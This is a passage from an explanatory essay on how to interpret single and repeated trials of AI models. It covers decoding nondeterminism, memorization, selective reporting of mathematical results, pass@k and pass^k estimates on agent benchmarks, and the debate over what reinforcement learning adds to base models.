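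5*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]

The average of this over all the tasks is 0.271. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25, its average must be between about 0.054 and 0.072. That average is the chance that one run fails at a randomly chosen task and the next run solves it. Devstral-2 fails 36.5% of the time, so we divide by 0.365 to find that after it fails at a task, a new run has a 15% to 20% chance of solving it.

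A uniform prior would have given a chance of one in three. The real figure is lower because Devstral-2 nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, and most of its failures are on tasks it rarely solves. One failure by this agent is therefore fairly good evidence that the task is hard for it, even though its overall score is high.

Small differences early in a run can decide whether it succeeds. At the usual temperature, two runs of the model DeepSWE-preview on the same task typically diverged at the fifth token. At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, they typically diverged at the 56th. In all the tests, the first difference came within the first 1% of the run.

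Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steady either. Qwen3-32B, with the same scaffold, scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at that setting, a slightly wider range than at its usual temperature.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe a pair of runs that closely resembles Austin's putt. In both, Qwen3-32B had to add the same feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites, at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

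The prompt and settings were the same, and the model plainly attempted the task in both runs. It would be strange to say that it was able to do the task in one run and unable in the other. But one success and one failure don't show that it *usually* succeeds, so it may be much less reliable than Austin's golfer.

### If the same seed fails every time

If a tester replays a failed run with the same random seed and the computation is reproducible, the model will make the same mistake every time. Does that mean it was unable to do the task?

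The replays do prove that something caused the failure, as the objector in *Ifs and Cans* insisted about the missed putt. The seed and the other conditions together were enough to produce it. But all 1,000 replays repeat a single draw, so they aren't 1,000 pieces of evidence against the model, and the table of failures in a row doesn't apply to them.

Suppose the tester tries 1,000 new seeds and the model succeeds with 950 of them. The original seed was one of the 5% or so with which the model fails, and it has nothing to do with the task. Saying that the model was unable to do the task with that seed only repeats that it failed, just as Locke's reply only repeated that Austin missed the putt.

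The failure therefore came from the random draw and does not show that the model lacks the ability. Anyone who gives a model no credit for a proof it finds on one lucky seed in a million should also not count a failure on one unlucky seed against it.

A failure is more serious if its cause recurs in ordinary use. For instance, if the model fails whenever a problem contains a table, rerunning it with new seeds won't help, and users need to know about this limitation.

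### Why temperature zero doesn't remove chance

Engineers call the temperature-zero setting greedy decoding. The same prompt often gives different answers at this setting, even though there is no random draw.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

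The differences come from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

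When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But these routines are slower, and in one test they took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly use fully reproducible computation for debugging and verification, and not for serving users.

Such tiny errors matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same texts twice individually and once in batches of 32. The two individual runs matched exactly. In the batched run, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the scores of the two leading tokens had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all positions.

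Greedy decoding doesn't remove these near ties, so the model remains sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Rewording a question changes the inputs to the calculation, not just the rounding, so it can easily reverse a near tie and may reverse larger gaps too.

Jiang and Zhai showed how much wording can matter on ordering questions, although they used ordinary sampling rather than greedy decoding. When they sent GPT-4.1 the same prompt twice, it gave the same answer 96.4% of the time. When they changed every statement like "Amy is in front of Bob" to an equivalent one like "Bob is behind Amy", the figure fell to 80.2%. For GPT-5, it fell from 93.7% to 81.4%. Most of the changed answers therefore came from the new wording rather than random variation between runs.

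Two runs of a model can produce different text and still get the same result. Verma changed only the software routine that computes attention, one part of the model, and got different text for 55.1% of math problems at temperature zero. The scores with the two routines were 90.2% and 92.6%, so most of the differences didn't affect whether the answer was right.

The effect can be larger on harder problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of greedy decoding on competition math problems, using 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these combinations. The variation almost disappeared when the computer stored numbers with more digits.

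A tester who sees a model fail at temperature zero can't rule out a chance miss just by running the same prompt again, because if the computation is reproducible, the second run will repeat the first. The tester would learn more by rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, or by turning sampling back on and trying several seeds. Temperature zero may also be a poor setting for the test. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the coding tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature zero.

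## What does one successful sample show about a model?

One successful sample proves that the model's success rate under those conditions is above zero. People learn little from that alone, since almost any text is a possible output of a language model. They want to know how high the rate is.

If a model's success rate on a task were below 5%, a single attempt would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding. One success therefore rules out rates below 5% at 95% confidence, but a rate of 6% is still possible. Even this modest conclusion assumes that the tester ran the model once and would have reported a failure too.

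### How easily could a guesser have done it?

A right answer is better evidence of ability when it is harder to get without the ability. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(success, if the model has the ability) ÷ P(success, if it doesn't)

To update on a success, we multiply the odds that the model has the ability by this ratio. Suppose a model with the ability succeeds 95% of the time and a model without it can only guess. Suppose also we thought before the trial that there was a 10% chance the model had the ability.

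| Task | Guesser's chance | Likelihood ratio | Chance of ability after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "ei" or "ie" in "seize" | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Multiple choice with four options | 25% | 3.8 | 30% |
| Giving a whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 950 | 99% |
| Producing one particular 20-token answer | 1 in 10⁹⁴ | about 10⁹⁴ | practically 100% |

The correct spelling of "seize" in Kenny's example barely changes the odds. A long proof changes them greatly because, although many different texts may prove the same theorem, they are a vanishingly small share of all texts of that length.

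A ratio like 10⁹⁴ overstates the evidence, because nobody seriously suspects a language model of picking its tokens at random. A more realistic comparison is between a capable model and one that writes plausible proofs but gets only one in 10,000 right. If the capable model would succeed half the time, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.0001, or 5,000. One success would then raise the probability that the model is capable from 1% to 98%.

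Other explanations can lower the ratio much further. If there is a 1% chance that a model without the ability would have reproduced the proof from its training data, the ratio can't be more than 50, however long the proof is.

A success and a failure on the same task can also differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. If Kenny spells "seize" correctly, the odds that he knows the spelling go up by a factor of 1.9, but if he gets it wrong, they fall to a tenth of what they were. On hard research problems, a success is the stronger evidence. Suppose a capable model solves such a problem on 30% of runs and an incapable one on 0.1%. One success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 300, while one failure reduces them by only about 30%. So it can be reasonable to be impressed by one success on a hard problem and give little weight to one failure.

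### The right answer for the wrong reason

Some successes show nothing about an ability even though they aren't due to luck. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, someone tells a model to output 57 whatever they ask, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. It would presumably give the same answer on every run, so repeating the trial would only make a careless tester more confident that the model can add.

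In a second version, the model is told to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to output 57. Harding and Sharadin think that in both versions the model is doing something other than adding, and that its output matches the sum only by coincidence.

Their test for a genuine attempt detects both coincidences. The answer should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. The model in the first version fails the first part because it still answers 57 when the tester replaces 23 with 24. The model in the second version will probably fail the second part by outputting a different number when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+".

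A tester can also check the rival explanation directly. If the model is only following the instruction to output 57, then changing the number in the instruction to 61 should change the answer to 61.

The test needs some adjustment for models that sample their tokens. A model that adds correctly 95% of the time will occasionally change its answer after a harmless rewording by chance, so testers should compare success rates over several runs of each version. If the task is to write a proof or a program, the text will differ from run to run, so testers should check whether the output is still correct after the rewording, rather than whether it uses the same words.

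Models can also partly fail the second part, as GPT-5 did on Jiang and Zhai's reworded ordering questions. That is a weakness, but concluding that GPT-5 never worked out the order would be too harsh.

A high score on a whole test can be a coincidence, just as a single right answer can. Harding and Sharadin describe research on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. This shortcut often gives the right answer, but it also implies that "The man bit the dog" follows from "The dog bit the man." When the researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts fail, BERT's performance fell.

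### Answers the model has seen before

Memorized answers are a common kind of coincidental success. If a test question and its answer were in a model's training data, a correct answer may show only that the model memorized it. Harding and Sharadin mention researchers who set out to test GPT-4's causal reasoning and found that it had largely memorized their dataset.

The first part of the test applies directly. The tester takes a well-known problem and changes a number so that the published answer becomes wrong. A model that works out the answer should give the new one, but a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old one. However, competition problems often have numbers that make terms cancel, and changing one may make the problem much harder. A model could then fail the new version even if it had worked out the original answer. Changes that leave the method of solution the same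 are safer.

Another approach uses problems that had no published answer when the model was trained. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then can't have memorized a solution. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026), First Proof, a challenge by 11 mathematicians, used ten previously unpublished research problems.

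This only works if the problems really are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that GPT-5 had found solutions that already existed. Its success wasn't luck or a mistake, and finding forgotten solutions is useful. But like Pius XII's English speeches, it was evidence of a different ability from the one people first credited.

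### The best of many attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 1% of runs. If its developer runs it 300 times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The developer can then publish the successful output, which may look exactly like the output of a much better model.

Another model might solve the problem on half of its runs. If the published success was the only attempt, the likelihood ratio in favor of this better model is 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50. If it was the best of 300 attempts, the ratio is only about 1.05, because the better model was almost certain to succeed at least once and the worse one had a 95% chance. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts to judge how strong the evidence is.

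A report that included the failures, showing one success in 300 attempts, would be overwhelming evidence that the model's success rate is closer to 1% than to 50%. Failures can go unreported without anyone being dishonest, because people naturally share a model's most impressive outputs and forget the dull ones.

Developers can also choose which problems to report. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Ten solutions would be far more impressive if OpenAI had tried ten problems than if it had tried 1,000.

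In September 2026, after a survey that drew over 600 replies, an advisory group of mathematicians published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. It asks AI companies that release many results at once to report how many problems of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve, and to explain how the companies chose the problems.

OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted with its next large release, a week later. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the company published 372 sets of results after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which makes the rate for full solutions about 6%.

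Leech and his co-authors add that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. A company could get either figure from the same model by choosing easier or harder problems, which is why the mathematicians also asked how labs choose their problems. The 9% is also a share of problems, not runs, so if the model had several attempts at each problem, its success rate on a single run was lower.

### A proof on the third day

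In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since the late 2000s. The conjecture concerns polynomials, but it implies that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system used several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

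One correct proof settles a conjecture, whether the model found it on the first attempt or the millionth, so mathematicians who care only about the conjecture can ignore the failures. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof. Lean has certified it, and human experts have gone over it and understood it. Neither reason depends on how often the system fails.

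The failures do matter if we want to know whether the system can prove theorems of this kind in general. If PSI had picked this one problem in advance and run the system once, the success would rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate below 5% on comparable problems. If it had instead tried 100 comparable problems and solved only this one, the results would rule out a rate above 5%. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth from the fact that the proof came on the third day of a run.

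It is also unclear what should count as a trial. A run that lasts for days may include thousands of abandoned ideas and failed proofs of intermediate steps. It seems fair to count the whole run as one success if the claim is about what the system can do in several days. The proof is much weaker evidence about what the underlying model would do if somebody simply asked it for one.

We also don't know how much of the credit belongs to the model. Aaronson says he doesn't know the role of PSI's *harness*, the software that organizes the model's work. Even a product sold under a single name can combine several models, as Scientific American reports of ChatGPT-5.5 Pro. A success by such a system is evidence about the whole system, and only indirectly about any one model in it.

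PSI's system later improved its result twice while working on related problems. This suggests the first proof wasn't a complete fluke. But improving a proof is usually easier than finding one, so the improvements don't count as two more successes of the same kind.

Aaronson was surprised not to find the conjecture among the results OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. He assumes OpenAI tried it. If he is right, OpenAI's model failed at the same problem, and the company did not publish the failure.

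Successes on *other* problems are better evidence of general ability. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic followed a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, one of the central problems of number theory, with a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This means, roughly, that certain formulas cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. OpenAI released its own proof that VP ≠ VNP later the same day.

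PSI's result brings the number of famous problems solved with Anthropic's models to three. Suppose these models had only a one in 1,000 chance of solving each such problem, and people had tried them on 100. The chance of three or more successes would be about one in 6,600. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, even if there were dozens of unpublished failures. But the three proofs may have come from different models and different harnesses, so they are better evidence about the company's best systems as a group than about any one of them.

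### When somebody counts the failures

Fixing a list of problems in advance makes failures harder to hide. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such a list as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. On its list of 68 Erdős problems, Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

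Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. The table shows the totals for all its attempts with that model.

| Problem | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 | 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 | 4 |
| No. 1 | 4 | 2 |
| No. 548 | 3 | 1 |
| No. 571 | 3 | 1 |
| All others | 172 | 0 |

The model succeeded on 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. For each of the 14 successes, we used the table to calculate the share of the *other* attempts at the same problem that succeeded. These shares average 76%, so someone who saw one of the successes, picked at random, could have expected another attempt at that problem to succeed about three times in four. This estimate is rough, because it rests on five problems and the conditions varied, but it is far above the overall success rate of 7%.

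One success was therefore good evidence that the model could solve that particular problem again, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the list, most of which the model never solved. The average also hides large differences in how reliably the model solved each problem. It solved problem 548 on one attempt in three and problem 74 every time, but a published proof of the first would have looked just as impressive as a published disproof of the second.

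The cost of a successful attempt can mislead in the same way. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved.

An attempt counted as a success only if the model wrote its proof in Lean, so some of these failed attempts may have contained a good idea that the model couldn't formalize within the budget. Formalizing a proof can be an enormous job. Epoch AI notes that an OpenAI model's proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

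First Proof also fixed its list in advance, but the result was very different. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems, and The Sociable reports that OpenAI believed at least five of the proofs were correct. That was in February 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems. The older model wasn't necessarily better. The First Proof mathematicians had already solved their problems, so they knew that humans could prove each one, while nobody had solved the Erdős problems. Both lists consist of research-level mathematics, but success on one is weak evidence about the other.

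## What do repeated trials reveal that a single trial hides?

A single trial provides little evidence of how often a model succeeds, and repeating it gives a much better estimate. A model that scores 50% on a test may solve every task half the time, or it may always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. One run of the test looks much the same in both cases, but repeated runs help to distinguish them.

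### pass@k and pass^k

Testers describe repeated trials of a task with two measures. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. Milletarì and Kundu credit the standard way of estimating pass@k to Chen and colleagues (2021), who were testing models that write code, and pass^k to Yao and colleagues (2024). For a task with success rate *p*, the formulas are:

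pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Suppose a model succeeds on a single trial with probability *p*. Pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* trials, which is one minus the chance that all *k* fail. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If *p* is 0.7 and *k* is 3, pass@k is about 97% and pass^k is about 34%. Both calculations assume that *p* stays the same and that no trial affects another. When *k* is 1, both measures equal *p*.

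As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any success rate above zero. Susie, who hits one bullseye in 1,000 throws, has a pass@k of 2% for 20 throws, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Pass^k approaches zero for any success rate below 100%. A golfer who holes 96% of his three-foot putts has a pass^k of 44% for 20 putts, 2% for 100 and 0.03% for 200.

So at large *k*, a model that succeeds only by fluke can still score high on pass@k, while even a good golfer would score low on pass^k because of an occasional missed putt. A high pass@k then shows little more than that success is possible, which is all the possibility account requires for ability. Neither measure is very informative unless we also know *k*.

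### Estimating them from a record of trials

Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate both measures from a record of *c* successes in *n* trials. The standard estimates are:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*, and it is zero when there are fewer than *k* trials to choose from. The first estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* recorded trials that contain at least one success. The second is the share that contain only successes.

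Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, and we want to estimate pass@3 and pass^3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials. Only one of these groups is all failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119 ÷ 120, or about 99%. Another 35 are all successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35 ÷ 120, or about 29%. These estimates differ from the 97% and 34% above because those figures assume that *p* is exactly 0.7, which seven successes in ten trials can't establish. But the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that if the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the estimates would average to the true values.

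It would be simpler to put the observed success rate, *c* ÷ *n*, into the original formulas, but for pass^k this "plug-in estimate" is too high on average. Suppose a model succeeds half the time and we run it twice, so the true pass^2 is 25%. A quarter of the time it succeeds twice, and the estimate is 100%. Half the time it succeeds once, and the estimate is 25%. The rest of the time it fails twice, and the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 37.5%. It is too high because the plug-in formula can count one successful trial as both of the successes that pass^2 requires.

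### What 20 trials per task showed

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced Thinkingbox in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. It is a test of 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to a program. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on each task. In each trial, the model talks to a user simulated by another language model and uses software tools to read and change a company's records. It succeeds only if the records end up with every required change and no others. For 30 of the tasks, its final message must also meet certain requirements.

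The software resets the records before each trial, so one attempt can't affect the next. But the simulated user's wording varies, so some of the variation in the results comes from the user rather than the agent. Li and colleagues also count system errors as failures.

The table shows five of the models. The last two columns would agree if Li and colleagues had used the unbiased estimate of pass^20.

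| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once in 20 (pass@20) | Solved all 20 times | Reported pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.5% | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.2% | 30.62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 45.6% | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 13.4% | 17.60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 8.7% | 11.75% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, so someone who ran each model once would probably have thought them about equally good. But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks every time, never solved 147, and had mixed results on only 129, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth of the 18 models by average success rate and second by pass^20. Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20.

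GPT-5.2's average of 46% mixes tasks that it almost always solves with tasks that it almost never solves, so the average is a poor guide to its chance on any particular task. It solved 44 of the 507 tasks 20 times in a row, failed 77 others 20 times in a row, and succeeded about 49% of the time on average on the remaining 386. If it had a 46% chance on every task, the probability that it would solve even one of them 20 times in a row would be about one in 10,000.

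Even 20 trials leave some doubt about a single task. We saw earlier that 20 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 14%. By the same arithmetic, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a success rate as low as 86%. So with more trials, GPT-5.2 would probably fail at some of the 44 tasks it solved in all 20.

### Why the reported pass^20 is higher than the share always solved

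GPT-5.2 solved 8.7% of the tasks in all 20 trials, yet its reported pass^20 is 11.75%. There is only one way to choose 20 trials from 20, so the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks the model solved every time, or 8.7%. Li and colleagues reported the plug-in estimate instead because the unbiased one scores every task with fewer than 20 successes as zero, which makes it hard to tell weak models apart.

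The plug-in estimate gives partial credit for near misses. A task with 19 successes scores 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, a task with 18 scores 12%, and a task with 17 scores 4%. For GPT-5.2, the partial credit equals about 16 fully solved tasks. Thirty tasks at each of these three levels would produce the whole difference.

The unbiased estimate gives a task no credit for 19 successes in 20 trials, which may be too low, since the model's true success rate on that task could be 99%. It gives full credit for 20 successes, which may be too high, since a task with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of producing 20 in a row. These two errors balance out on average. The plug-in estimate gives some credit for 19 successes but still gives full credit for 20, so it tends to be too high. For a task with a true success rate of 90%, pass^20 is 12%, but the plug-in estimate averages about 26%.

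The figure for Claude Opus 5 exactly matches the share of tasks that the model solved every time, which would be a strange coincidence if the model had solved any task 18 or 19 times. That row may therefore use the unbiased estimate, so it may not be strictly comparable with the others. The ranking doesn't depend on this, because Claude Opus 5 also had the most tasks that it solved every time, with 241 to GPT-6 Astra's 231.

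### Fewer trials, similar gaps

Even three trials per task can show how inconsistent a model is. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks written by professional software engineers. The agents had to answer questions about a large program, write tests for it, or reorganize its code without changing what it does. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded on 43.5% of trials but solved 29.2% of tasks all three times.

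If GPT-5.4 had a 43.5% chance of solving each task, it would have solved only about 8% of them three times in a row. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, that figure would have been 43.5%. The actual figure lies between the two, so the model's success rate must differ a lot between tasks, but many of its results also depend on luck. Some of that luck may come from the marking, since another language model checks part of each answer.

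On easier tests, a model can have a nearly perfect pass@3, the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds, but a much lower pass^3, the chance that all three succeed. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports five trials on each of 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to simulate physical systems. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%.

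*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as the share of tasks that an agent solves on every run. Adding runs can lower this share but never raise it, so an agent may look more reliable because it had fewer runs. We therefore can't compare a pass^3 from one test (three runs per task) with a pass^20 from another (twenty runs per task), even if the tasks are equally hard.

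### Separating differences between tasks from luck between runs

If we pick a task at random and run a model on it once, the result can vary for two reasons. We may happen to pick an easy or a hard task, and the model may have a lucky or an unlucky run. The hierarchical model in Milletarì and Kundu separates these sources of variation:

variance of one result = *V*(tasks) + *V*(runs)

*V*(tasks) is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and *V*(runs) is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true success rate on a task. If a model always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the others, none of its variation is between runs, whereas all of it is if the model solves every task half the time.

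*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated runs of a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs, so luck accounted for a little over a fifth of the total. Using the averages and standard errors in Thinkingbox, we estimate that luck between runs accounts for about 15% of the variance for GPT-6 Astra and slightly more than half for Kimi-K3, the two models with nearly equal scores.

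The Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* also compares new runs with the original benchmark's recorded runs. The new runs tended to be worse on tasks where the recorded run had succeeded and better on tasks where it had failed. We should expect this whenever results depend partly on luck, because the recorded successes include some lucky runs and the recorded failures include some unlucky ones. These changes almost canceled out, so they didn't show up in the overall average.

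Milletarì and Kundu also use their model to calculate how precisely a test measures a model's average success rate. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the formula is:

variance of the average = *V*(tasks) ÷ *M* + *V*(runs) ÷ (*N* × *M*)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as coming from 400 different tasks would have given 2.5 points, making the test look almost three times as precise as it was.

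The first term matters only if we want to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. If we care only about these 20 tasks, we can make the average as precise as we like with enough runs, but more runs can't show how the model would do on tasks outside the set.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have used pass@k to study what models gain from one kind of reinforcement learning. Developers start with a *base model*, which has mainly learned to predict text. The model attempts many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree over whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it succeed more often at things it could already do.

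In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

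This can happen if training improves a model on some problems and makes it worse on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate has risen from 5% to 30%, but its average pass@128 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied makes existing successes more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. By contrast, they found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could extend that range.

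### Are the base models guessing?

A model given many attempts can get the right answer by guessing. Answers on AIME24, one of the tests that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer to a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large *k*, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, as with Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM.

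They therefore read some of the solutions themselves. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest grade-school problems, and 24 of these had at least one solution with correct reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 of 25. On AIME24, where they could check far fewer problems, the base model had correct reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six. They also found that base models overtook trained ones on coding problems, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing.

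Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k counts right answers that base models reach by faulty reasoning. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

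Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for right answers can improve reasoning. The training method they analyze compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. Let *s* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, *a* the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and *b* the chance that unsound reasoning does. Before the method rescales the rewards, attempts differ from the group average by these amounts:

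sound reasoning: (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*)

unsound reasoning: −*s*(*a* − *b*)

For example, if *s* is 0.5, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, attempts with sound reasoning score 0.35 above the average and the others score 0.35 below it. Training then makes sound reasoning more likely, even though the program checks only the answers.

This argument doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who also think that training makes successful reasoning more frequent. Both formulas assume that the base model already reasons soundly some of the time. The experiment is a stronger objection because it suggests that, on some problems, the trained model reaches the answer by sound reasoning and the base model wouldn't do so in 1,024 attempts. But the experiment relied on a fairly small language model to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues confirmed the judge's reliability with manual checks, though there were too many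 solutions to check them all by hand. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand, which is more trustworthy for each solution, but they covered few problems, most of them easy.

### Newer results on training

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues for short training. It examines 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got wrong at temperature zero before training and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled the untrained model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. It succeeded on 23.5% of attempts, which seems far too often for guessing. Someone who saw only the two temperature-zero results for each problem would miss this and might conclude that training had taught the model to solve 29 new problems. Much of the benefit from training came from better answer formatting, although longer training also modestly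 improved reasoning.

Milletarì and Kundu found a similar pattern on Thinkingbox. Training raised the average success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from about 52% to 61% and improved its pass^k, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90, though many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. They also warn that pass@k before training doesn't limit what a model can achieve afterward.

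Standard reinforcement learning has trouble with problems a model almost never solves, because it needs a success to reinforce. The training on Thinkingbox used groups of eight attempts. About 83% of such groups contain at least one success if the model solves the task 20% of the time, but fewer than 1% do if it solves the task once in 1,000 attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that models learned a new action once the training included enough groups where that action succeeded. The researchers could calculate the required number before training, and it held across several training methods and model sizes.

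A fluke can therefore be useful to the developer, even if it is poor evidence that the model already has the ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when every attempt at a problem fails, training needs some outside structure before the model can learn anything from rewards. If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues found applies to the usual training method, not to reinforcement learning in general.

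Part of the dispute is about the word "ability". Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's potential if the model solves it in any of *k* attempts. On the threshold account, a model that goes from solving a problem 1% of the time to 60% of the time has probably gained an ability. Both sides could accept the same success rates and still disagree about whether training had added anything new.

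### Ann's two decks

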